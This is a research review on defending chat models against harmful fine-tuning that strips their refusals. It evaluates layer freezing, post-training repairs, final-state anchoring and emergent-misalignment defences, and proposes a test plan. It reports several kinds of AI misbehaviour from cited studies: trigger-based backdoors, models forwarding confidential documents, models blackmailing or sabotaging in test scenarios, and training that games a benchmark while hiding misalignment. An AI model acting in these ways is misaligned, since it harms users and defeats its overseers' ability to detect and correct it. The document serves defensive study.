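Harmful examples can get into fine-tuning data by accident or on purpose. A company might upload old support conversations without noticing that a few contain dangerous instructions, while an attacker might collect such examples to remove the model's refusals. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for comparing safeguards, and *Antibody* (2026), which proposes one, both account for either possibility. The training works the same way in both cases, but an attacker can choose the number and content of the harmful examples, as *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2025) assumes.

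A safeguard that works up to a certain number of harmful examples can protect against accidents, but an attacker can add more. The provider doesn't know in advance how many harmful examples the data will contain. Good performance on the customer's task doesn't show that the model is still safe. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) points out that such an attack succeeds because intact task accuracy hides the loss of safety.

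### Finding where refusals can be restored

Lee and colleagues ran the most direct test of freezing as a safeguard against harmful data. They used LoRA to train six chat models, from four families and with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 5 to 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. After training on 100 examples, the models refused between 0% and 6% of AdvBench prompts, down from over 90%.

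The damaged models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A simple classifier fitted to the original model's activations still separated the two when Lee and colleagues applied it to the damaged model, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.995 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Base models that had never learned to refuse separated them almost as well as the chat models did. The ability therefore seems to come from pretraining, and harmful fine-tuning seems to break the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it.

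To find where that link could be restored, Lee and colleagues ran the original and damaged models side by side on the same text. They replaced the damaged model's entire internal state at one layer with the original's, repeating this for every token of the reply. At early layers this had no effect, because the damaged layers that followed still prevented a refusal. At a certain depth, refusals returned abruptly. They defined the recovery depth as the first layer at which the refusal rate reached half the rate achieved by replacing the last layer's state. In Llama-3.1-8B this was around layer 15 to 17 of 32, counting from zero. States copied from a harmless prompt produced refusals at most 10% of the time, so the refusals were not simply caused by disrupting the model's state.

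### Freezing up to the recovery depth

Restoring the original state at that depth is enough to bring back refusals despite the changes in later layers, so an obvious defence is to freeze every layer up to that depth. Lee and colleagues did this and repeated the training with 100 harmful examples. As a control, they froze the same number of layers at the other end of the network, to separate the effect of which layers were frozen from the effect of training less of the model.

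The table gives refusal rates over three runs. The last column shows the recovery depth after training with the freeze.

| Model | Frozen layers | Before training | Nothing frozen | Frozen | Control | New recovery depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–17 of 32 | 92–96% | 0% | 0–1% | 0% | 27–28 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0–15 of 32 | 99–100% | 1–6% | 0–3% | 1–4% | 17 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0–16 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–2% | 0–2% | 6–7% | 18 |
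| OLMo-2-13B | 0–20 of 40 | 99–100% | 0–2% | 0–1% | 0–2% | 22–23 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0–31 of 48 | 97–99% | 0–1% | 0% | 2–7% | 35–40 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0–39 of 48 | 91–93% | 0% | 0–1% | 0–1% | 43 |

Freezing preserved almost no refusals on any model, though a judging model rated somewhat fewer responses as unsafe. Training the unfrozen layers in full instead of with LoRA gave the same result on Llama-3.1-8B.

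Freezing SPPFT's bands of middle layers did little better, despite good results on ordinary data. With 100 harmful examples, the refusal rate was 0–1% on Llama-3-8B, 0–10% on Llama-2-7B-chat, 1–5% on Phi-3 and 12–19% on Gemma-2B. For all four models, Lee and colleagues could not distinguish the effect of freezing the published band from that of freezing an equally wide band elsewhere in the model. On Llama-2-7B-chat, the refusal rate was slightly higher with the other band frozen (5–14%).

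The recovery depth had to end up above the frozen layers, because those layers compute exactly what they did before and replacing their output with the original model's changes nothing. The distance it moved is more informative. In Llama-3.1-8B, it moved from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28, about ten layers above the frozen ones. In the other models, it ended up two to nine layers above the frozen ones. When Lee and colleagues froze only layers 0 to 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, the recovery depth stayed at 15. Training apparently did its damage in the usual layers unless they were frozen, and then did it in much later ones.

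Fine-tuning on harmful examples could remove most refusals even when very few layers were trainable. With only the last layer trainable, refusal fell to 11% or less on four of the six models. It stayed at 66–73% and 90–96% on the two OLMo models, but a model with one trainable layer has little capacity to learn a customer's task. Training only the first four layers removed most refusals from all six models, so freezing a band of middle layers is not a reliable safeguard if the first four stay trainable.

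### How much contamination a freeze can tolerate

With fewer harmful examples, freezing often helped. These are the refusal rates from runs in which the data contained only harmful examples, but not many of them:

| Model | Harmful examples | Nothing frozen | Frozen up to recovery depth | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 10–18% | 95–98% | 30–50% |
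| Tulu-3-8B | 25 | 1–5% | 21–52% | 1–5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 0–2% | 33–60% | 26–35% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 5–13% | 85–93% | 80–87% |

On Llama-3.1-8B, freezing still protected refusals when the data contained ten harmful examples, but had stopped working by 25. OLMo-2-13B kept its refusals at five and ten examples even with nothing frozen, so there was no damage to prevent.

The control shows that the position of the frozen layers matters on Llama, OLMo-2-7B and Tulu. It is less useful for Yi, because the first 40 and last 40 of its 48 layers overlap in 32. On Llama, the two sets have 18 layers each and share only four.

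A provider is more likely to receive a mixture of harmful and ordinary examples. Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100 examples with different harmful shares:

| Harmful share | Nothing frozen | Layers 0–17 frozen | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0–10% | 74–92% | 2–6% |
| 15% | 0–2% | 8–14% | 0–2% |
| 35% | 0–2% | 0–4% | 0–2% |

At 5%, the frozen model also achieved nearly 90% of the unrestricted model's improvement on the ordinary task, measured by loss on unseen answers. This is the best evidence that a freeze can protect a customer whose data accidentally includes a few harmful examples.

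The percentages could mislead a provider with larger datasets. In a set of 100 examples, 5% is five harmful examples and 15% is fifteen, which fits the purely harmful runs, where the freeze stopped working somewhere between 10 and 25 examples. If the number of harmful examples matters more than their share, a customer with 5,000 examples could include only about ten harmful ones, or 0.2%, before the freeze stopped working. Lee and colleagues kept the dataset at 100 examples in these runs, so they could not separate the effect of the number from the effect of the share.

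### Five checks for a defence

Lee and colleagues also tested a repair that removes the two largest components of the LoRA update after training. It restored refusal to 76–100% on four models. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, it restored only about a third of the original refusal rate after longer training that changed more of the weight matrices, and an attacker who took the repair into account made it useless. From these failures they drew five checks for any defence that relies on having located a behaviour:

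1. Test it against an attacker who knows about it. Both the freeze and the repair ended with no refusals.
2. Report the range over which it works. The freeze on Llama-3.1-8B held at five harmful examples and failed by 100.
3. Measure refusals of harmless requests too. One repair brought refusal of harmful prompts to 98%, but the model then also refused 66% of plainly harmless ones.
4. Compare it with a matched control. Against the adaptive attacks, a repair modelled on SafeLoRA did no better than shrinking the whole update by the same amount.
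5. Give the defender a way to notice failure. A detector designed to warn that the repair would not work flagged only 3 of 14 failures.

Keeping secret which parameters are frozen would not help against harmful examples. In the freezing experiments, the attack was ordinary training on such examples with some layers fixed. A customer who uploads them doesn't need to know which layers are fixed, because the optimiser automatically changes the others.

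### Redundancy as the explanation

Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*, attribute such failures to redundancy. A large model has so many parameters that many different changes to them have the same effect on its output. Blocking some of these changes leaves others available. Wei and colleagues suspected the same after their own freezing test.

A freeze slows harmful learning without stopping it. Let $g_i$ be the slope of the loss on the harmful examples with respect to parameter $i$. Under plain gradient descent, treated as continuous motion, the loss changes at the rate

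$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}}{dt} = -\sum_{i\ \text{trainable}} g_i^2.$$

Freezing a parameter removes its term from the sum, but the loss keeps falling until every remaining slope is zero. If the frozen parameters account for 90% of the sum, learning starts at a tenth of its former speed. This slower learning would explain why a freeze can work with a few harmful examples and fail with more, since in Lee and colleagues' purely harmful runs, more examples also meant more training steps. But their mixed runs all had the same number of steps, so the harmful examples themselves must have caused the difference in results there.

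Lu and colleagues tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B by training on harmful examples under various constraints. In one run, they penalised the distance between the current parameters and the original ones. Between steps 60 and 600, attack success rose from 8% to 73%, while the distance stayed at about 0.9, less than half the distance that ordinary training on film reviews produced. Penalising changes in the activations of every layer failed in a similar way. Lu and colleagues present the parameter-distance result as evidence against EWC, but their penalty treated all parameters alike, unlike EWC's.

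They also confined training to a small random slice of the parameter space, equivalent to about 1.4 million adjustable numbers in a model of eight billion parameters. Attack success exceeded 65% in all eight trials, each with a different slice. The resulting changes were almost perpendicular to one another, but this is to be expected when the slices are chosen at random. There are evidently many ways to remove refusals. But a random slice overlaps a little with every direction that matters to refusal, so these trials don't show that training can remove refusals without changing the important parameters. Lee and colleagues' runs are better evidence for that, because the layers they had identified could not change.

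### Repairing the model afterwards

One response to redundancy is to leave the parameters unfrozen and repair the model after fine-tuning. Freezing confines all the harmful learning to the unfrozen parameters. Without freezing, much of that learning may occur in the parameters that normally support refusal, where a provider can find and undo it.

Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLSR*, restore what they call safety-critical neurons, though the method selects individual entries of the LoRA factors. It has four steps:

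1. Before fine-tuning, build a reference model that refuses more firmly than the original. If $W_0$ is the LoRA update after basic safety training and $W_a$ the update after further preference training, the reference uses $W_a + 0.9\,(W_a - W_0)$, which goes further in the same direction.
2. Select the 20% of LoRA weights that matter most to the reference model's safe responses.
3. After fine-tuning, measure in each layer how far these weights have departed from the reference.
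4. Overwrite them with the reference values, mainly in the layers where they have changed most.

In Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on 1,000 film reviews and harmful examples, the repair cut attack success from 34.2% to 8.1% when 1% of the data was harmful, and from 73.8% to 27.3% when 30% was harmful. Accuracy on the reviews did not fall. A model that answers about a quarter of harmful requests is still far from safe, as one would expect if some of the damage lies outside the selected weights.

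Restoring the selected weights worked much better than restoring random ones. With 5% harmful data, attack success was 56.6% without a repair, 46.1% after restoring randomly chosen weights and 20.4% after restoring the selected ones. On a news-classification task, over half of the improvement came from the extra safety added to the reference model in the first step. Attack success on that task was 55.7% without a repair, 44.4% with the original model as the reference and 29.9% with the safer one.

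*Antidote* (Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024) deletes weights instead of restoring them. It runs the fine-tuned model on 2,000 harmful requests with harmful answers, computes Wanda scores and sets the highest-scoring weights to zero. On Llama-2-7B, average attack success across five shares of harmful data from 0% to 50% fell from 73.5% to 60.9%, and task accuracy fell from 95.0% to 93.1%. Deleting more weights lowered attack success further but reduced accuracy by increasing amounts. With a quarter of the weights deleted, attack success was 57.0% and accuracy was 80.1%.

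Antidote's Wanda scores seem to have little to do with harmfulness. When Huang and colleagues calculated them on harmless data instead, attack success was only 1.1 percentage points higher on average. This fits with Wanda measuring how active a weight's input is, not what the weight does. Much of Antidote's effect may therefore come from disrupting the fine-tuned model in general.

*SLDR* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) repairs a model after fine-tuning by training a LoRA adapter on two of its layers, using 100 refusals. To choose the layers, the method scales each layer's weights up and down and measures how refusals change. It selects the layer that most increases refusal and the one that most reduces it. The model uses the adapter only when a request's activations resemble those of known harmful requests, so other requests get the customer's model unchanged. Attack success was close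 to zero even when 90% of the training data was harmful. Any harmful request that the system fails to recognise goes to the unrepaired model.

### Constraining the final state

Lu and colleagues' own reply is to constrain the model at a point that every response has to pass through. Just before a language model chooses a token, it holds a final state $h$, and the score of each token $t$ is $h^\top w_t$, where $w_t$ is a fixed vector for that token. If $h$ stays the same, so do the probabilities of the next token, whatever has changed in the layers before. Their method, Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR), adds a penalty to the fine-tuning loss:

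$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert h_\theta(x_k) - h_{\theta^*}(x_k)\rVert^2.$$

The $x_k$ are $K$ harmful requests, called anchors, and $\theta^*$ is the original model. With eight anchors, training took 7% longer. Attack success on Llama-3.1-8B stayed between 4% and 8% as the share of harmful examples in the data rose from 5% to 30%. Even a single anchor reduced attack success from 67.8% to about 6%.

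The protection depended on which layer was constrained. When Lu and colleagues applied the same penalty at layer 2 instead of the last layer, attack success was 76.8%, and at layer 30 of 32 it was still 55.9%. As in Lee and colleagues' experiments, leaving a couple of layers near the output unconstrained was enough to undo the protection.

The table compares the methods on the same task, classifying film reviews, with 10% harmful data. Each cell gives attack success, then task accuracy.

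| Method | Model | Without the method | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLSR | Llama-3-8B | 67.9% / 95.0% | 27.6% / 95.2% |
| Antidote | Llama-2-7B | 79.0% / 95.1% | 61.2% / 93.1% |
| Antidote, retested by Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 11.4% / 92.4% | 1.6% / 84.8% |
| SLDR | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 11.4% / 92.4% | 0.0% / 92.4% |
| SBR | Llama-3.1-8B | 67.8% / 94.6% | 5.8% / 94.2% |

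Results can be compared safely only within a row or between the two rows from Zhang and colleagues. With nearly the same model, task and share of harmful data, unprotected attack success was 67.8% in one laboratory and 11.4% in another, which used a different judging model and a smaller batch size. Antidote's 1.6% in the retest is weak evidence of how it would perform under the heavier damage in the other rows.

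In the main experiments behind these figures, the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence. Lu and colleagues also tested a stealthier attack, which trains the model to comply only when a request contains a secret trigger. SBR cut attack success on such requests from 65.7% to 4.7%, but the attack was not designed to evade SBR. The anchored state also determines only the first token of the reply, so the penalty does not directly constrain later tokens.

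SBR could make a model refuse harmless requests. Lu and colleagues explain that a single anchor works because harmful requests have similar final states. These were an average distance of 2.5 from the anchor, compared with 6.8 for harmless inputs. However, the harmless inputs were film reviews, which differ from harmful questions in many ways besides harmfulness. A harmless question about killing a computer process might also have a final state close to the anchor, and measuring accuracy on film reviews would not show whether the model refused it.

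SBR resembles replay more than freezing, since it runs harmful requests through the model throughout training and leaves the parameters free to move. DER, the replay method that matches stored logits, also withstood 30% harmful data in Alssum and colleagues' tests on a different model and task. Lu and colleagues did not compare SBR with DER, so it is unclear whether anchoring the final state works better than matching the original model's outputs.

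## Whether alignment is protected or only the benchmark

Nearly all the results so far come from one kind of test, in which researchers send a model harmful requests and count how many it answers. Alignment also includes being honest, not flattering users and respecting limits on tool use. Fine-tuning could make any of these worse even if the model still refuses harmful requests.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes a case of this kind, though the experiment was not about freezing. Several models trained to follow a written character afterwards answered at most 1.4% of harmful requests. On questions designed to reveal broader misbehaviour, 15% to 40.5% of their answers showed subtle misalignment, compared with 1% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The count includes answers flagged as politically sensitive, so it may overstate the problem, and no model showed egregious misalignment on these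 questions. But in another test, two of the models forwarded confidential documents to an outside address, which gpt-oss-20b declined to do. A developer who checked only refusals would have missed both the subtle misalignment and the forwarded documents.

### What a mask inherits from its calibration data

If a mask's test prompts resemble its calibration data, as they did in Wei and colleagues' experiments, a good result shows only that the mask works on prompts of that kind.

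The mask could even make other behaviours worse. Suppose the frozen parameters account for 80% of the total importance for refusing the calibration requests, but only 20% for honesty. If the other parameters moved as before, freezing these would cut the estimated damage to refusals by 80% and to honesty by 20%. But the other parameters usually have to move further to learn the new task. If their squared movement grows by 30%, the estimated damage to refusals is $0.2 \times 1.3 = 26\%$ of what it would have been without a mask, and the damage to honesty is $0.8 \times 1.3 = 104\%$. Compared with using no mask, the model would do much better on the refusal benchmark but slightly worse on honesty.

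Developers can easily underestimate how much a mask depends on its calibration data. Li, Su and colleagues selected safety neurons in Llama-3-8B-Instruct using ten sets of harmful requests, nine of them from the same source. They removed neurons that also mattered for ordinary instructions, then measured how the overlap among the selections shrank as they added one set at a time. When one of the nine similar sets was added last, the overlap fell by only 3.3%, which made the selection look stable. When the set from the other source was added last, it fell by 23.7%. A developer who checks a mask by resampling a single dataset could therefore wrongly conclude that it is stable.

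They also built sets that each contained one kind of harm, such as cybercrime, drugs or human trafficking. SNIP and Wanda selected more similar weights for sets with more similar requests, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77. There were only five such sets, so each correlation was calculated from ten pairs. The correlations for neurons were much weaker, at 0.12 to 0.28. All the sets contained only harmful requests, so the experiment doesn't show how much a mask for refusals would share with a mask for honesty.

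An experiment with robots gives more direct evidence that the choice of calibration data affects what survives. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Act on What You See*, trained a navigation model in two stages, first to give people more room than objects and then to avoid collisions. After the first stage, the model made the right distinction in 96% of paired scenes, up from 53% originally. They then ran the second stage with increasing amounts of protection:

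| Protection during the second stage | Scenes with the right distinction |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| EWC, scored on ordinary safe scenes | 87% |
| The same, with part of the network frozen | 84% |
| The same, plus EWC scored on pairs of people and objects | 93% |

Scores from ordinary scenes preserved much of the behaviour, but adding scores from examples of the behaviour preserved more. The last row includes all the earlier protections, so it doesn't show how well the scores from those examples would have worked alone.

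### When two safety measures disagree

The result also depends on how researchers score the responses. When Lee and colleagues used both a search for refusal phrases and a judging model, Llama Guard, the two methods gave different results for about a tenth of responses. Most of these contained no refusal phrase, but Llama Guard rated them safe.

Freezing layers made such disagreements more common. In the runs with 100 harmful examples, the share of responses that contained no refusal phrase but were rated safe rose from 7% with nothing frozen to 30% with layers frozen up to the recovery depth. The table gives the results for each model, with ranges across three runs.

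| Model | Safe without a refusal phrase, nothing frozen | Same, layers frozen | Rated unsafe, nothing frozen | Same, layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% | 9% | 94–98% | 89–92% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 6% | 32% | 89–94% | 53–74% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11% | 38% | 84–94% | 49–72% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 8% | 54% | 89–95% | 23–63% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5% | 25% | 92–98% | 65–84% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10% | 21% | 87–96% | 70–86% |

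These responses were fluent, with only one of the 535 from the frozen runs garbled. Two thirds of the 535 contained an explicit legal or ethical warning. Typically the model restated the request and then commented on it. When asked for a program to steal a company's data, one model replied that creating it is illegal and unethical, and gave no code. This reply is harmless, but a search for refusal phrases counts it as a failure.

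Freezing preserved almost no explicit refusals on these models, but it did prevent some harm. This benefit was large on OLMo-2-13B and small on Llama-3.1-8B. On most models, freezing the same number of layers at the other end of the network gave almost none of this benefit, which suggests that the position of the frozen layers mattered.

The two measures diverged even more when only the last four layers were trainable. Qwen2.5-14B then explicitly refused only 1–3% of harmful prompts, yet Llama Guard rated only 0–2% of its responses unsafe. The freeze therefore appears to have failed almost completely if judged by refusals, but to have succeeded almost completely if judged by Llama Guard's ratings. A developer who wants the model to decline clearly should rely more on the refusal rate, while one who mainly wants to avoid giving dangerous help should rely more on the Llama Guard ratings.

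Testing on only one set of harmful prompts can also make a repair look better than it is. Lee and colleagues' repair, which removes the two largest components of the LoRA update, restored refusals to 98% of their original rate on AdvBench, but to 92% on HarmBench and 87% on StrongREJECT. The repair uses no calibration prompts, so AdvBench may just be the easiest of the three.

### Recognising harm is not the same as being aligned

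Examining the model's activations instead of its responses may not avoid these problems. Lee and colleagues fitted a simple classifier, called a probe, to activations, and it still separated harmful from harmless prompts after the models had stopped refusing. Such probes also worked almost as well on models that had never been aligned.

The AUROC was 0.91 to 0.94 for three base models and 0.95 to 0.98 for their aligned versions. A classifier that used only the words in the prompts reached 0.83 to 0.85. Finding this separation after fine-tuning is therefore little evidence that alignment has survived.

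A probe can also keep ranking prompts well after fine-tuning has greatly changed their scores. When Lee and colleagues kept the cut-off they had set on the original model, the probe's accuracy on the damaged models was 60% or lower in 49 of 72 cases (guessing would give 50%). Fine-tuning had shifted the scores for all prompts, so the old cut-off no longer separated the two groups.

The probe finding complicates the case for freezing a band of middle layers. Shen Li, Liuyi Yao and others chose their band partly because chat models' activations there showed a gap between harmful and harmless prompts that pretrained models' activations did not. They compared whole activation vectors, whereas a probe uses only the direction that best separates the prompts, so both findings can be right. But even if freezing preserves a model's ability to recognise harmful prompts, the model may still comply with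 them.

### Helpful and harmful training share directions

If safety occupied a separate part of the model, protecting that part might preserve alignment as a whole. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such a part in five Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion parameters. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version to find the directions in which alignment had changed each weight matrix most. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on 20,000 mathematics problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful requests with harmful answers.

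The mathematics update and the harmful update lay in the alignment directions to about the same extent, and no more than they lay in random directions. The alignment directions did have a stronger effect on behaviour. Keeping only the part of the mathematics update that lay in them improved mathematics more than keeping an equally large random part, and doing the same with the harmful update increased harmfulness more.

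Ponkshe and colleagues found that removing the alignment directions from a fine-tuning update reduced harmfulness about as fast as removing random directions, but lowered accuracy on school mathematics faster. They had fine-tuned the models on a mixture with 20% harmful data, which raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 74% to 81% and its harmfulness from 1.30 to 1.96 on a scale of 1 to 5.

They also compared the updates with one another. Let the columns of $Q_V$ and $Q_W$ be perpendicular unit vectors along the main directions of two updates, with $k_V$ and $k_W$ directions each. Their overlap is

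$$\frac{\lVert Q_V^\top Q_W \rVert_F^2}{\min(k_V, k_W)},$$

which is 0 if the two sets of directions are perpendicular and 1 if one set contains the other. If safety had directions of its own, alignment and harmful fine-tuning should overlap most, because they push the same behaviour in opposite ways. Instead, the largest overlap was between the helpful and harmful updates. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that there is no distinct safety subspace and that defences based on one face fundamental limits.

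The finding is a problem for SafeLoRA, which projects updates onto alignment directions. It is less relevant to masks on single weights, as a small example shows. Take two updates to a matrix with two rows and two columns:

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Both change the layer's output along the direction $(1,1)$, so their overlap is 1, the highest possible. But they change different weights, and a mask could block $A$ without affecting $B$. The reverse can also happen:

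$$C = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad D = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & -1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

These updates have an overlap of 0 but change the same four weights, so no mask could block one without blocking the other. A mask could therefore be useful even without a safety subspace, and finding such a subspace wouldn't have guaranteed that a mask would work.

About half of the weights that Wei and colleagues scored as most important for safety also ranked among the most important for general ability. Excluding parameters that matter for general ability makes the safety selection less stable. Li, Su and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B-chat by measuring the overlap among selections made with ten calibration datasets. The exclusion roughly halved the overlap for Wanda, to 0.27–0.35, and cut it from 0.62 to 0.16 for neurons. The parameters that seem specific to safety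 are thus the ones whose selection depends most on the calibration data, so there is little reason to expect a mask chosen on refusals to protect alignment in general.

Ponkshe and colleagues found similar overlaps in the activations. Two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently share more directions with each other than with mathematics problems. This is compatible with the probe's success, because two sets of activations can vary along the same directions and still have different centres, which is enough for a linear classifier to separate them. Their statement that safety is not linearly separable therefore goes further than the overlaps justify.

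### Emergent misalignment as a test of breadth

In 2025 Jan Betley and others reported that models trained to write insecure code also began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, including suggestions of self-harm. They called this emergent misalignment. It is a demanding test for a mask calibrated on refusals, because the training data contains no requests the model would refuse and the harmful answers are about subjects other than code.

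Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared four defences on this problem. None froze parameters or penalised changes according to Fisher information. They were:

- a KL penalty, which discourages the model's output probabilities on the training data from departing from the original model's
- LDIFS, which penalises changes in the model's activations
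- SafeLoRA
- interleaving, which adds ordinary harmless requests and good answers to the training data, here 5% of its size.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 5,400 examples of insecure code or of subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. A judging model rated the fine-tuned model's answers to 24 general questions and to held-out questions from the training subject. The first three columns of the table average the published figures for the four datasets. The last column comes from separate training on arithmetic in which the plus and multiplication signs swap meanings, a harmless task that requires unfamiliar behaviour.

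| Defence | Misaligned answers, general questions | Incoherent answers, general questions | Misaligned answers, training subject | Accuracy on swapped arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% | 30.0% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% | 0.0% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% | 29.4% |
| SafeLoRA | 10.8% | 3.3% | 20.5% | 28.6% |
| Interleaving | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% | 29.4% |

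The third column measures how well the model learned the bad advice in the data. A defence that only slowed learning would lower the first and third columns together. SafeLoRA reduced both by 43% on average, so most of its benefit could have come from weakening the update as a whole, although the proportions differed widely between datasets. The KL penalty was more selective, but it prevented the model from learning the swapped arithmetic at all. It did not prevent learning on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese.

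Interleaving came closest to stopping the spread of misalignment without affecting what the model learned, and it used only about 270 extra examples. Its main flaw was that it did not reduce incoherent answers, and it made them more common on the security data. Results were similar on a 32-billion-parameter model, where the KL penalty reduced emergent misalignment by 93% and interleaving reduced it by 90%. Without a direct comparison, there is no basis for assuming that a mask could compete with these methods.

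The closest relative of a static mask in this area works on activations. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, first fine-tune a model on bad financial advice until it becomes misaligned. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features, to find features whose activity changed. They keep a small set that can both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the damaged one. A penalty then restrains these features when they fine-tune the original model. For features that rise with misalignment, it is

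$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \max\big(0,\ z_k(\theta) - z_k(\theta^*)\big)^2\right],$$

where $z_k$ is the activity of feature $k$, $\theta$ the current parameters and $\theta^*$ the original ones. A matching term covers features that fall.

Constraining features found with financial advice also reduced emergent misalignment in six other subjects, including health, law and insecure code. A high penalty reduced emergent misalignment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 93%, but it also reduced learning of the training subject by 4% and raised incoherent answers by 2.7 percentage points. Ustaomeroglu and Qu used separate prompts to choose the features and to test the method, and several models to judge the answers. This is good evidence that a narrow constraint can sometimes give broad protection.

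But misalignment returned under prolonged training, apparently through other features or layers, much as harmful fine-tuning worked around frozen layers. The method also requires the developer to first produce the failure in order to find the features. A developer who scores parameters only on refusals has no such example to help choose which parameters to freeze.

The amount of emergent misalignment varies a lot between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, with the problem concentrated in models above 200 billion parameters. Kaczér and colleagues saw up to 26% misaligned answers in a 7-billion-parameter model, so the datasets and the definition of "consistent" probably matter. Before crediting a mask with preventing misalignment, a developer should confirm that the same training causes misalignment without the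 mask. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also found that models usually learn the task before they become misaligned, and that stopping early avoided most cases while retaining over 90% of task performance. Early stopping is therefore another simple method that a mask should outperform.

### When the test improves and alignment does not

Developers can also improve a benchmark score without improving the behaviour it is meant to represent. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes behaved badly in fictional scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant resisted, which lowered misbehaviour on the test from 22% to 15%. Examples with better ethical reasoning lowered it to about 3%,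 and a larger set of them to about 1%.

Training on cases very close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. A dataset with about one twenty-eighth as much text, in which the assistant advises users about their own ethical dilemmas, improved the test score as much. Training on it also gave the best results in an older version of the audits.

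Freezing can only preserve what a model already does, but a developer who tries many masks (choices of which parameters to freeze) and keeps the one that scores best is still fitting the choice to the test. Suppose 20 masks are equally good, each with a true attack success rate of 20%, and the developer tests each on a different 100 prompts. The lowest measured rate will average about 13% by chance. Retesting the chosen mask on new prompts would correct this bias, but finding out whether the mask protects more than refusals would take a different kind of test.

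Kutasov and colleagues also attribute the original failure to the fact that nearly all of Claude 4's training in avoiding harm used ordinary chat without tools, and did not carry over well to situations where the model could act. A mask calibrated on chat refusals might similarly preserve the model's answer to a question about stealing data without protecting whatever stops the model from copying the data when it has tools.

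### A test plan

A developer who wants to know whether a mask protects alignment could proceed as follows.

1. **Set some behaviours aside before computing any scores.** These should include at least one kind of harmful request and one language missing from the calibration data, as well as behaviours other than refusal. For honesty, the developer could use MASK, the lying test in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. For sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the developer could ask factual questions twice, once plainly and once after the user has stated a wrong answer, and count how often the model changes its reply. Tests with tools could check whether the model respects a stated restriction.
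2. **Compare four models.** These are the original, one fine-tuned without a mask, one with a random mask of the same size and one with the scored mask. If unrestricted training doesn't damage a behaviour, the test cannot show that the mask protects it.
3. **Score harmful prompts in two ways.** Count explicit refusals and have a separate model judge the harm, then read a sample of the responses on which they disagree.
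4. **Measure refusals of safe requests that sound dangerous.** The original models in one of Lee and colleagues' experiments refused 3.5% of these. A much higher rate after fine-tuning would mean that some of the apparent protection comes from refusing too much.
5. **Check what the model learned.** The new task should be one of the tests, alongside a harmless task that requires a real change in behaviour, such as the swapped arithmetic. All the fine-tuned models should reach about the same score on the new task before the developer compares their safety.
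6. **Test at several points in training and keep one set of prompts for the end.** Misalignment can appear late, and prompts used to choose the mask no longer give an unbiased estimate of its effect.

The number of prompts limits what a clean result can show. Suppose the model fails on none of 100 independent harmful prompts. A true failure rate $p$ would produce that result with probability $(1-p)^{100}$, and setting this to 5% gives

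$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03.$$

A failure rate of about 3% is therefore compatible with the result at 95% confidence. Across 10,000 harmful requests, that would mean around 300 failures. Lowering that upper limit to 1% requires 299 prompts without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% requires almost 3,000.

Similar prompts provide less information than independent ones. If the 100 prompts are 20 ideas with five wordings each, and results for the same idea have a correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much information as 33 independent prompts, and the limit rises to about 9%. Repeated answers to the same question have this problem too, so thousands of answers to Kaczér and colleagues' 24 questions would still cover only 24 situations.

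Detecting a fall in honest answers from 90% in one model to 85% in another with 80% power takes about 680 prompts per model, or fewer if both models answer the same prompts. The developer should decide beforehand how large a loss would be acceptable, because a small test can miss a real loss.

These limits apply only to prompts like the ones in the test, so no sample size can make up for a missing kind of situation. Anthropic similarly cautions that evaluations like those run with Petri, a tool that uses one model to audit another, are only proxies for real-world misalignment.
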